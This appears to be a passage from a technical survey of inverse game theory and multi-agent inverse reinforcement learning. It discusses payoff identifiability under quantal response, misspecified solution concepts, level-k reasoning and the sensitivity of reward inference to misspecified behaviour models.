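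With the right C, the answer is unique exactly when two conditions hold. The rank condition requires as many independent equations as there are weights. A feature with the same value for every joint action would violate it, because adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect on play. The non-uniformity condition requires that the players not choose all their actions equally often. If they did, the equations would imply payoffs of zero, and with zero payoffs the predicted play is the same at every temperature.

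When both conditions hold, the errors in the estimated payoffs and temperature shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded rounds. For a given N, their size depends on the probability of the rarest action and on how different the equations are. In the game Q, both players' probabilities approach 0.4 as the temperature falls, so the two equations become nearly identical and small errors in the frequencies have large effects on the estimate of w.

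If the rank condition fails, the observer can still report a set of payoff and temperature pairs. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* keeps every pair that satisfies the normalisation and solves the equations to within a margin that depends on the amount of data. Choosing the margin requires an upper limit on the temperature, because errors in y have a larger effect when τ is large.

In a Markov game, the method assumes that long-run values, not immediate rewards, are weighted sums of features with the same weights in every state. The observer can therefore pool the equations from all states, so play in one state can supply information that is missing in another. The method then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the long-run values to obtain the rewards. The normalisation here fixes the size of the long-run values, which depends on the transition probabilities as well as on what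 the players want.

A wrong C multiplies the estimated temperature and every payoff by the same factor, so the relative payoffs stay the same. If the true length is 5 and the observer assumes 10, both estimates double. This doesn't affect an observer who only wants to know which features matter most, but the estimated temperature is no more reliable than the assumed C. For example, if two equally noisy pairs of players play the same game, one pair for double the stakes, an observer who sets C = 1 for both will conclude that the pair with higher stakes is twice as rational.

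### When the players differ in temperature

Neither Liao and colleagues nor *Blind Inverse Game Theory* covers players with different temperatures, but the consequences follow from the logit equations. In a zero-sum game, the same payoffs appear in both players' equations, but the row player's equations contain its temperature τ₁ and the column player's contain τ₂. An observer who assumes a common temperature weights one set of equations too heavily relative to the other, which distorts the relative payoffs as well as their scale.

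In the game Q, the row player's temperature is 1 and the column player's varies. The observer assumes that both temperatures are 1 and, as before, that mismatches are worth 0.

| Column player's temperature | Row plays first action | Column plays first action | Inferred θ₁ (true value 3) | Inferred θ₂ (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.421 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
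| 4 | 0.562 | 0.450 | 0.02 | −0.43 |

When the column player is four times as noisy as the row player, the observer infers that the row player hardly cares about matching on the first action and dislikes matching on the second. Normalisation cannot correct this error because it only rescales the estimates. The observer also cannot detect the error from the fit, because two equations with two unknowns have an exact solution.

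In larger games, the observer can estimate the ratio τ₂/τ₁ along with the payoffs if there are more independent equations than payoff weights. The equations remain linear when the ratio is added as an unknown. This works because the game is assumed to be zero-sum. Both players have the same amount at stake, so any difference in how sharply they respond must come from their temperatures.

In a general-sum game, each player's equations contain only that player's own payoffs and temperature. A difference in temperature therefore does not distort any player's relative payoffs, but it prevents the observer from comparing the players' stakes. A driver who avoids crashes more consistently than another may care more about them or may make fewer errors. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up the players' rewards, as the central controller did in the early traffic experiment of Natarajan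 and colleagues. Normalising each player's payoffs to the same length would allow a comparison, but only by assuming that all the players care equally.

Differences between individuals also matter when an observer pools the records of many people. Suppose half of a population has temperature 0.5 and half has temperature 2. If one of two actions is better by 2, they choose it 85.7% of the time on average, and if it is better by 4, they choose it 94.0% of the time. An observer who fits a single temperature will conclude that the larger difference is only 1.54 times the smaller one. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer model such populations in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In one version, players know how responsiveness varies among the others, and in another, they systematically underestimate how responsive the others are.

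### How much depends on the shape of the noise

The original definition of QRE is broader than the logit formula. Each action's payoff receives a random disturbance with an average of zero, and the player takes the action with the highest disturbed payoff. The logit formula results if the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without some restriction of this kind, QRE can exactly match any play that gives every action some probability, in any one-step game. This remains true even if the disturbances must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

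In their construction for two actions, action A is worth 1 less than action B. A's payoff has a disturbance of +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and B's payoff has none. The player then takes the worse action 90% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with another probability, and adjusting the negative disturbance to keep the average at zero, produces any other frequency of choosing A.

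This objection is serious for the inverse problem. As Haile and colleagues point out, if known payoffs do not restrict behaviour, behaviour in a single game can reveal nothing about unknown payoffs. The payoffs of 3 and 2 recovered above therefore depend on the logit formula as well as on the data. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is weak evidence unless the added assumptions rule out much of what the players might have done, but they do not reject QRE.

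In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied to an earlier draft of Haile and colleagues' paper by restricting the players' responses instead of the noise. Their main conditions are that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that players choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the other payoffs stay the same. Haile and colleagues note that some plausible kinds of noise violate the first condition, for instance when the disturbances vary more for some actions than for others.

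In the example, that condition alone is enough to bound the ratio of the payoffs. The row player chose its first action less than half the time, so its second must have been better, meaning 0.391 θ₁ < 0.609 θ₂. The column player's choices imply in the same way that 0.489 θ₁ > 0.511 θ₂. Together these require both payoffs to be positive and θ₁ to be between 1.05 and 1.56 times θ₂ (the true ratio is 1.5). The observer can therefore learn that the row player wants to match, and roughly how the payoffs for the two matches compare, without assuming the logit formula or a common temperature. However, when the column player's temperature was 4, the same reasoning would not have determined the sign of θ₂.

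Another reply is to compare behaviour across games, assuming that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use this idea to test QRE without choosing a formula for the noise. In the simplest case, with two versions of a game, the test requires players to shift probability, on the whole, towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen. An observer who does not know the payoffs can also use a known change in them to fix the scale. If the fine of 1 reduces the row player's probability of choosing its first action to 0.391, the temperature is 1, and if the fine reduces that probability to 0.479, the temperature is 10. This works only if the fine does not itself make the players more careful. Haile and colleagues report that experimenters who vary the payoffs typically fit a new noise parameter to each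 version.

The logit formula also has the weakness of assuming that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, illustrate this with a choice between a train worth 1 and identical buses worth 0.9 each. At temperature 1, the formula predicts that a traveller takes the train 52% of the time if there is one bus, but only 10% of the time if there are ten. A real traveller might treat the ten buses as a single option and still take the train 52% of the time. An observer who lists all ten as separate actions will then infer that the train is better by 2.4 instead of 0.1. The inferred rewards therefore depend on how the observer divides behaviour into actions.

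Gui and Taşkesen propose fixing the distribution of each action's disturbance but not how the disturbances depend on one another. Their players optimistically assume the dependence that makes their best option look most valuable. This model no longer fits every possible behaviour, and it can keep the train's share from falling to zero as the number of buses grows.

### Learning more from imperfect followers

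Noise can make inference much easier if its form is known. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The leader might be a platform that sets prices or a security agency that decides which targets to guard. The leader knows its own payoffs and wants to learn the follower's.

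They give an example in which the follower always gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another:

| | Follower takes the worse action (0.9) | Follower takes the better action (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff from strategy 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's payoff from strategy 2 | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower never takes the worse action, so the leader chooses strategy 2 and never learns how close the follower's two payoffs are. With λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues cite from experiments with people, the follower takes the worse action 32% of the time. The leader then loses about 31 per round with strategy 2 and earns about 32 with strategy 1. The follower's mistakes make it riskier for the leader to ignore the worse action, but the leader can also infer from them that the two actions have similar payoffs for the follower.

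Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower n. Against each leader action, the logarithms of the follower's probability ratios give the differences between its n payoffs. If the leader can observe the probabilities exactly, m different commitments are therefore enough to recover everything that affects the follower's choices, however many actions the follower has. They need not be pure actions, but none may be a combination of the others. If the leader sees only one choice per round, the number of rounds is of the order

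m log(mn/δ) / (ρ ε²),

where ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and the error in the payoffs is ε/λ. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

The advantage disappears as the follower approaches perfect rationality, because its worse actions become too rare to observe, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's bound. When the follower mostly chooses one action, Wu and colleagues have the leader mix its strategy with a random one to try to make other responses more attractive. This helped in their simulations, but the error still grew as the follower became more rational.

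Unlike an ordinary observer, the leader can also change its own strategy to see how the follower ranks actions in every row of the payoff matrix, not just in one weighted combination of rows. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies the same response model to followers who choose from a continuous range of actions.

Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows λ. A leader who doesn't know λ can recover only λ times the payoff differences. That is enough to plan against the same follower, but not to predict how a more careful follower with the same goals would behave.

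### Rationality parameters fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted λ to play in games with known payoffs, to measure how strategically a player reasons. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) did this for seven language models and then withdrew much of what they had first reported. Their data came from 1,855 games played in February 2026. In one type of game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge.

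The raw transcripts showed that some models had used their entire limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software had silently recorded a fixed move instead. This happened in 99.5% of the claim-game records for Kimi K2 and 86% for GPT-5-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, the software recorded empty answers as defections. These made up 78% of Kimi K2's moves, so its published λ of 1.10 in that game measured the software's default.

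For the five models with usable answers in the claim game, the corrected values of λ run from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise against reading them as degrees of rationality, for several reasons:

- **Units:** λ multiplies payoffs, so counting the same points in tenths would divide it by ten. Values from games with different payoff scales are not comparable.
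- **Sampling:** A language model has its own temperature setting, which controls how randomly it selects words. The researchers kept it at 1.0 throughout, so the fitted λ mixes the model's preferences with the randomness of its output.
- **Assumed values:** The fit uses a simplified formula for the value of each claim, which does not match the payoffs of the game as played, and a fixed rule for what each model expects of its opponent.

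The prisoner's dilemma shows how wrong assumptions about payoffs can make a player look irrational. Excluding empty answers, the models cooperated about 90% of the time, yet for every model with complete answers the best-fitting λ was essentially zero, which means random play. The assumed formula mostly favours defection against a cooperative partner, so it fits steady cooperation best by treating the player as indifferent to payoffs.

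In the claim game, a simpler model that gave each language model a fixed tendency to bluff predicted choices outside the fitted data at least as well as every equilibrium and QRE model the researchers tried. But when they described the same incentives in more formal or more minimal terms, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. The cause is unclear because only the original wording used the word "bluff", and the new versions also displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently. A parameter fitted to GPT-4o-mini's play under one wording would therefore have predicted its play poorly under another.

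## Wrong assumptions about how the players respond to each other

Temperature describes how carefully a player responds to the others. The observer must also assume what the player is responding to, which could be a partner's interests, an opponent's likely moves, a shared signal or nothing. This assumption is the solution concept, and it has no counterpart in the single-agent setting.

### One record, several games

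Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An observer sees them cooperate every time. They cooperate because they are acting as a team to maximise their total payoff, which is 6 when both cooperate and at most 5 otherwise.

To separate the effect of the solution concept from that of the prior, let the observer's prior be centred on the true payoffs, with every payoff independent and equally uncertain. The MAP estimate is then the nearest set of payoffs that the assumed concept allows. For either player, it is:

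| Assumed behaviour | Both cooperate | Player defects alone | Partner defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team maximising its total | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Payoff depends only on own action | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

An observer who assumes Nash play sees that nobody defects and concludes that defecting alone is worth no more than cooperating, when it actually gains the player 2. Adversarial equilibrium, the concept from the general-sum soccer study, adds the condition that no player can be worse off when the other switches, so an observer who assumes it also misses the harm of being betrayed. In the last row, the player appears indifferent to every outcome. Each estimate explains the record perfectly under its own assumption, but three of them are wrong even though the prior was right.

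The team assumption has a weakness of its own. In the matrix notation used earlier for zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues show that the observed policies maximise the players' total reward exactly when

(B_π − B_a) D_π (r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0 for every joint action a.

A two-member team's play depends only on the sum of the members' rewards, so an observer cannot learn from it which member values what, however long they watch. The inferred split of the total between the members depends entirely on the prior.

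A correlated equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium only when the players' actions vary together. In the earlier example of Chicken with a traffic light, an observer who did not know about the light concluded that the penalty for a crash is exactly 2. An observer who knows about the light learns only that the penalty is at least 1, because with a smaller penalty a driver signalled to swerve would go straight instead. This bound is weak, but the true penalty of 10 satisfies it. Recording both drivers' actions in each encounter would also reveal the mistake of assuming that they act independently. Drivers who independently went straight half the time would crash in a quarter of their encounters, but these drivers never crash. Joint records would not reveal the mistake about the cooperating pair in the prisoner's dilemma.

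### The grid games

The most direct measurements come from two grid games in which Lin and colleagues inferred rewards from play under four solution concepts. Two agents walk home across a small board and bounce back if they try to enter the same square. In the first game they have separate homes, and in the second they share one and sometimes fail to get past a barrier. Lin and colleagues computed the agents' policies under each solution concept and inferred the rewards with a method built for that concept. They compared these methods with single-agent inference and with the decentralised method of Reddy and colleagues, which assumes Nash play. The table gives the normalised root-mean-square error of the inferred rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

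| How the agents played | Game | Matching method | Single-agent | Decentralised Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team maximising its total | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 1 | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| | 2 | 0.026 | 0.319 | 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium with highest total | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| | 2 | almost 0 | 0.311 | 0.083 |
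| Nash equilibrium with highest total | 1 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.103 |

In a coordination equilibrium, both players get the highest payoff available to them. In the experiment on this case, the agents earned a reward only if they reached home at the same moment. Single-agent inference had its largest errors in this case, probably because a reward that depends on only one agent's action cannot represent a condition on both agents' actions.

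The matching method performed best in every case, but the table does not isolate the error caused by assuming the wrong solution concept. In the last two rows, the decentralised method's assumption is true, and it imposes exactly the same inequalities as the matching method. Its error of about 0.10 must therefore come from how it chooses among the rewards that satisfy them. It selects a sparse reward under which the observed play beats the alternatives by a wide margin, whereas the matching method favours rewards that give the players a high total value. The decentralised method's error was almost the same when the agents played as a team, which its assumption does not cover. Lin and colleagues did not report a cleaner test, which would apply each of the four matching methods to the other three kinds of play.

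In a test of team play, agent B also acted on each inferred reward alongside the original agent A. In the first game, the mean squared shortfall in total value was 0.099 for the matching method, 0.223 for single-agent inference and 0.197 for the decentralised method. The matching method's reward error was about 40 times smaller than that of single-agent inference, but its mean squared shortfall was only about half as large.

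Lin and colleagues give three possible reasons for their good results. The agents never slipped in an unintended direction, the policies came from an algorithm that computes exactly the assumed equilibrium, and strong prior information and a tuned penalty helped. The second reason matters most here because that choice of algorithm guaranteed that the matching method used the correct solution concept.

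### Filling in what the observer did not see

The researchers reduced one of these advantages by hiding the policies in some of the first game's 72 states. In those states, they assumed that both agents chose actions at random. They then inferred the rewards as before, assuming that the agents played the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.

| States missing | Error in the inferred rewards |
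|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.117 |

One missing state caused almost half as much error as fifteen. With ten states missing, the method did worse than the decentralised method did with complete policies. The error grows unevenly as more states are missing, and the researchers report only one figure for each number of states, so some of this pattern may depend on which states they happened to draw.

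Random play is a poor substitute for missing data because, in equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions of equal value. An observer who fills in a missing state with random play therefore assumes that the agent was indifferent there. If the state is next to the agent's home, this implies that stepping inside is worth no more than walking away. The observer could avoid this assumption by dropping the inequalities for missing states, but would still need to guess how the players act there to calculate values elsewhere.

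### Treating the opponent as part of the environment

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, asked whether an observer who already knows both players' policies needs multi-agent inference. Such an observer can apply single-agent inference to the decision process that player 2's policy induces for player 1. This recovers a reward averaged over player 2's actions.

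In the game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, this average is 1/5 for both of the row player's actions when the column player chooses the first action with probability 2/5, so single-agent inference cannot find a preference between them. Multi-agent inference also uses the column player's choices, which in a zero-sum game are evidence about the same payoffs.

A player using rewards inferred by a single-agent method faced one using rewards inferred by a multi-agent method for 5,000 rounds in each setting. Both methods used the strong prior covariance. With the weak and strong prior means, the multi-agent player won every decided round at all three ball-exchange rates. With the medium mean, it won 77%, 63% and 62%. The strong mean contains more true facts than the medium one, so more accurate prior information did not reliably help the single-agent method.

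In their later general-sum study, Lin and colleagues matched a player using rewards inferred under adversarial equilibrium against one using rewards from the decentralised method. The decentralised player won no rounds in any of 18 combinations of prior and exchange rate. The decentralised method's Nash assumption was again true, because the players were in a minimax equilibrium. But the method used only a sparsity penalty, so its player may have lost as much because the method lacked prior knowledge as because its solution concept was less specific.

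### Responding to actions or to expectations

These methods need the rules of the game and a table of every state. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which is designed for larger games with unknown rules and uses a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

In a one-step game, imagine that the players take turns. Whoever's turn it is sees the others' current actions and chooses again, with probability

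P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) ∝ exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. After many turns, the combinations of actions settle into a stable distribution, which is the equilibrium. For games with many steps, the same process uses long-run values instead of immediate rewards. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), by contrast, a player responds to the probabilities of the others' actions without seeing the actions themselves.

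The new concept gives an explicit formula for each player's response, but not for the joint distribution of their actions. MA-AIRL therefore maximises a pseudolikelihood, the product of each player's probability of choosing its action given the other players' actions. Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, this leads to the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from this equilibrium.

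When the players share one reward, their response formulas all fit a single joint distribution. In competitive games they may not. Yu and colleagues rely on earlier results that the mismatch is small when the formulas are learned from enough data, but it can be large when the payoffs are given. Under the formula for Q with λ = 1, the row player answers the column player's first action with its own first action 95% of the time. But if the players take turns responding and we record the pair after each of the column player's turns, the row player is on its first action in only 5% of the cases where the column player is on its first action, because the column player has just moved to avoid a match.

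A more serious problem arises if the demonstrators chose simultaneously. Suppose they played the QRE of Q at temperature 1, where the row player chooses its first action with probability 0.489 whatever the column player does. Fitting the pseudolikelihood then values the first action at log(0.489/0.511) ≈ −0.04 relative to the second against either column action, whereas the true differences are 3 and −2. The observer would infer that the row player is nearly indifferent and that its payoffs do not depend on what the column player does. In longer games, the other players' actions also change the state, so the inferred reward can still reflect their influence through the state.

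This may be why MA-AIRL did well in simulated tasks about reaching and guarding places. The correlation between inferred and true returns was 0.88 when three agents had to cover three landmarks, and 0.85 when a speaker guided a listener. For MA-GAIL, an earlier imitation method, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.61. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true rewards.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) returns to players who respond to expectations. For each agent, its method, MAMQL, learns the value of each action averaged over what the other agents are likely to do, and assumes that the agent chooses higher-value actions more often. This is the QRE condition for a Markov game. MAMQL applies the training objective of IQ-Learn, a single-agent method, to each agent's induced decision process.

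They tested it in three simulations: collecting gems, some of which two agents can pick up only together; cooking soup in the game Overcooked; and driving four cars through an intersection. Average rewards were:

| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
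| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Learning each agent separately failed in the two tasks that punish poor coordination most. MA-AIRL did even worse in the gem game and at the intersection, but its failure cannot be attributed to the solution concept alone, because it also trains differently, with one network learning to tell recorded behaviour from behaviour that another generates. MAMQL's inferred rewards were also 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones, measured by squared error. However, as in the theory of noisy play, the demonstrations determine only an agent's reward averaged over the others' actions, and a regulariser determines the rest. Haynam and colleagues did not test the rewards with new partners or changed rules. They also warn that their demonstrators were simulated, and that people may have biases that this kind of noisy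 choice cannot capture.

### Players who look only a few steps ahead

Nash equilibrium and QRE assume that players correctly anticipate how the others behave. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

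For the inverse problem, this changes one ingredient of the logarithmic equations for noisy play. Let β(b) be the probability that the row player *expects* for column action b. Then

Σ_b β(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)).

QRE sets β equal to the column player's actual behaviour. For a level-1 player, β is uniform.

Suppose both players of Q are noisy level-1 players with temperature 1. The row player then chooses its first action 62% of the time, and the column player does so 38% of the time. An observer who assumes QRE, and as before sets the mismatches to 0, infers that matching on the first action is worth 0.5 to the row player and matching on the second is worth −0.5. The true values are 3 and 2. Under the inferred payoffs, the row player prefers its first action by 0.5 whatever the column player does. These payoffs fit the data exactly, but the observer has mistaken players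 who did not think about their opponent for players who have no reason to care what their opponent does. An observer who correctly assumes level 1 recovers only that the first match is worth 1 more than the second, which is true.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models on 13,863 choices people made in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model to some of the games and measured how much probability the model gave to people's choices in the rest. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody took. Even allowing for random errors, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two data sets.

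QRE and a related model of noisy reasoning predicted better on five data sets, and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which assume limited reasoning, predicted better on five others, including the pool of all ten. The best model overall was quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with errors that are rarer when they would reduce the player's payoff more. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors are separate features of human play. An observer who models only one will therefore tend to attribute the other's effects to the players' rewards.

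The depth of reasoning is hard to fix in advance. An influential recommendation for the cognitive hierarchy model put the average at 1.5 steps, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. At an average of 0.55, the model treats 58% of people as level-0 players, who choose at random. Because its higher-level players never make mistakes, level 0 probably has to account for everyone's errors. A model with noisy responses would attribute some of those choices to its temperature parameter.

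The level-0 model is also an assumption, and Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) that it affects the predictions for every higher level. They look for a better model than uniform choice. If people expect a naive opponent in Q to choose the first action 80% of the time, a level-1 row player at temperature 1 will choose its own first action 88% of the time instead of 62%, even though its reward is the same.

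### Players who do not know each other's goals

A player that reasons well can still mispredict the others if it is wrong about what they want. The soccer model rules this out by assuming that each player knows the other's rewards perfectly.

Suppose instead that the row player in Q wrongly believes the column player shares its payoffs. It chooses the first action because it expects the column player to do the same, which would give each of them 2. But the column player knows their payoffs differ and always chooses the second action, so the row player gets −1 when it could have had 1 by also choosing the second. An observer who assumes Nash play must conclude that the row player prefers the outcome worth −1 to the one worth 1, and so wants the actions to differ, when its choice actually came from a false belief about the column player.

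One of the MA-AIRL tasks has this kind of uncertainty. An agent tries to reach a target while an adversary has to work out from the agent's movements which landmark is the target and block the way. The agent therefore has a reason to disguise its goal, and an observer could mistake a detour made for that purpose for a preference for the route. The correlations with the true returns were 0.72 for the agent and 0.67 for the adversary, lower than in the two cooperative tasks. The task is also competitive, so the figures do not show how much of the difference comes from hidden goals.

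### Which methods handle which departure

In the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts*, Bergerson (2021) separates random errors from systematic ones and favours extensions of maximum-entropy inference for the random ones. How well these methods handle random errors depends on how the players interact. In one simulated study of two people balancing a ball on a beam, inference withstood noisy measurements when the players cooperated, but when they competed it deteriorated once the noise exceeded about 1% of the signal's power.

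Bergerson recommends equilibrium concepts broader than Nash, including correlated equilibrium and the concept used in MA-AIRL, when players coordinate or are not perfectly rational. Single-agent methods have inferred specific systematic errors, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences, but Bergerson found few attempts to do this for interacting agents.

Cognition-Aware MIRL infers each agent's depth of reasoning along with its reward, so it doesn't need to assume that the agents are in equilibrium. Its developers tested it on simulated games and on recordings of real drivers forced to merge. The method assumes that each agent's depth stays constant, but the driving data suggested that depth fluctuates while two drivers compete to go first. The tests covered only pairs of agents, although the developers say the method extends to more.

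## How large an error a slightly wrong model of behaviour can cause

An observer's model of behaviour will be only roughly right, even with a sensible solution concept and a realistic noise level. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred rewards, improving the model would bring the observer steadily closer to the true rewards. Nearly all the theory on whether this condition holds concerns a single agent.

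More data cannot correct a wrong model of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the observer's class of functions cannot represent the right policy or values, from behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator does not choose in the way the observer assumes. In the second case, more data give a more precise estimate of the reward implied by the assumed model, but the demonstrator's actual reward may be different.

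### What it means for a model to be robust

A behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the observer's model and g the one that really describes the demonstrator. A demonstrator with reward R\* follows the policy g(R\*), and an observer with unlimited data finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

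1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition guarantees that the inferred reward is within ε of the true one. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is right, which excludes cases where f gives accurate rewards only because g never produces the behaviours for which f would be inaccurate. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under f.

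These conditions must hold for every reward under consideration, so a single bad pair breaks them. A prior can relax this requirement. Suppose the true reward lies in some set with probability 95%, the observer chooses from that set whenever a reward in it fits, and f is ε-robust on the set. Then the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 95%.

In some models, any two rewards that produce the same policy are at distance zero from each other. Skalse and Abate prove that such a model is ε-robust exactly when the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind, and under it the inferred reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from estimation error.

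### Which mistakes each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) did not yet have a measure of distance between rewards. They counted two rewards as close enough if both had the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if both ranked all policies in the same order. They studied three models of behaviour: exact optimality; the noisy choice rule of Ramachandran and Amir, usually called Boltzmann rationality; and maximum causal entropy, in which an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, as in the entropy-regularised games of Freihaut and Ramponi.

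| Observer's model | The observer finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator | The observer finds the right order of all policies if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | fits the model exactly and shows every optimal action | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann rationality | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | differs from the model only in temperature |
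| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model would for a reward with the same optimal policies | differs from the model only in the weight on the bonus |

Exact optimality means that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If two routes are equally good and the demonstrator habitually takes one, an observer who expects to see every optimal action will conclude that the other is worse.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if the observer only wants the optimal policies. Suppose the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule at temperature 1, but acts at random in 2% of its choices between two actions. It still takes the better action more often, so the observer learns which one that is. However, the observer underestimates how much better it is. If the better action is worth 2 more, the observer infers 1.93, but if it is worth 6 more, the observer infers only 4.38, because the random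 choices then account for most of the mistakes. If a demonstrator usually takes a worse action out of habit, the observer is no longer guaranteed to learn the optimal policies.

Mistaking one of the two noisy models for the other can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. Suppose an agent chooses between a room with one door, worth 1, and a room with ten doors, each worth 0. At temperature 1 and without discounting, a Boltzmann agent chooses the first room 73% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent with a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus chooses the second 79% of the time, because it can act less predictably with ten doors to choose from. An observer who takes the second agent for a Boltzmann agent will infer that the room with ten doors is worth 1.3 more than the other, when it is worth 1 less.

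A wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies because it only rescales the reward, as discussed earlier for noisy play.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

To tell whether small mistakes have small effects, the observer needs a measure of distance between rewards. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because R and 10R can be far apart even though they lead to the same decisions, and a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite decisions.

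Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance. It relies on their earlier proof that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change turn one into the other:

- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent receives an amount on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving.
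- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average.
- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their standardised forms. To standardise a reward, one replaces it with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, then divides the result by its length. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, is 0.5 away from any reward that ranks some policies above others, so an inferred reward at that distance is no closer to the true reward than a constant one.

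An agent repeatedly chooses among three actions worth 3, 2 and 0. Swapping the first two values gives a reward function at distance 0.33 from the original, while multiplying all three by 10 gives one at distance 0.

The distance between the inferred and true rewards also bounds the loss from acting on the inferred one. Suppose someone switches policies because the inferred reward favours the new one. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For any two rewards, some such switch also loses at least another constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

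### Opposite goals behind nearly identical behaviour

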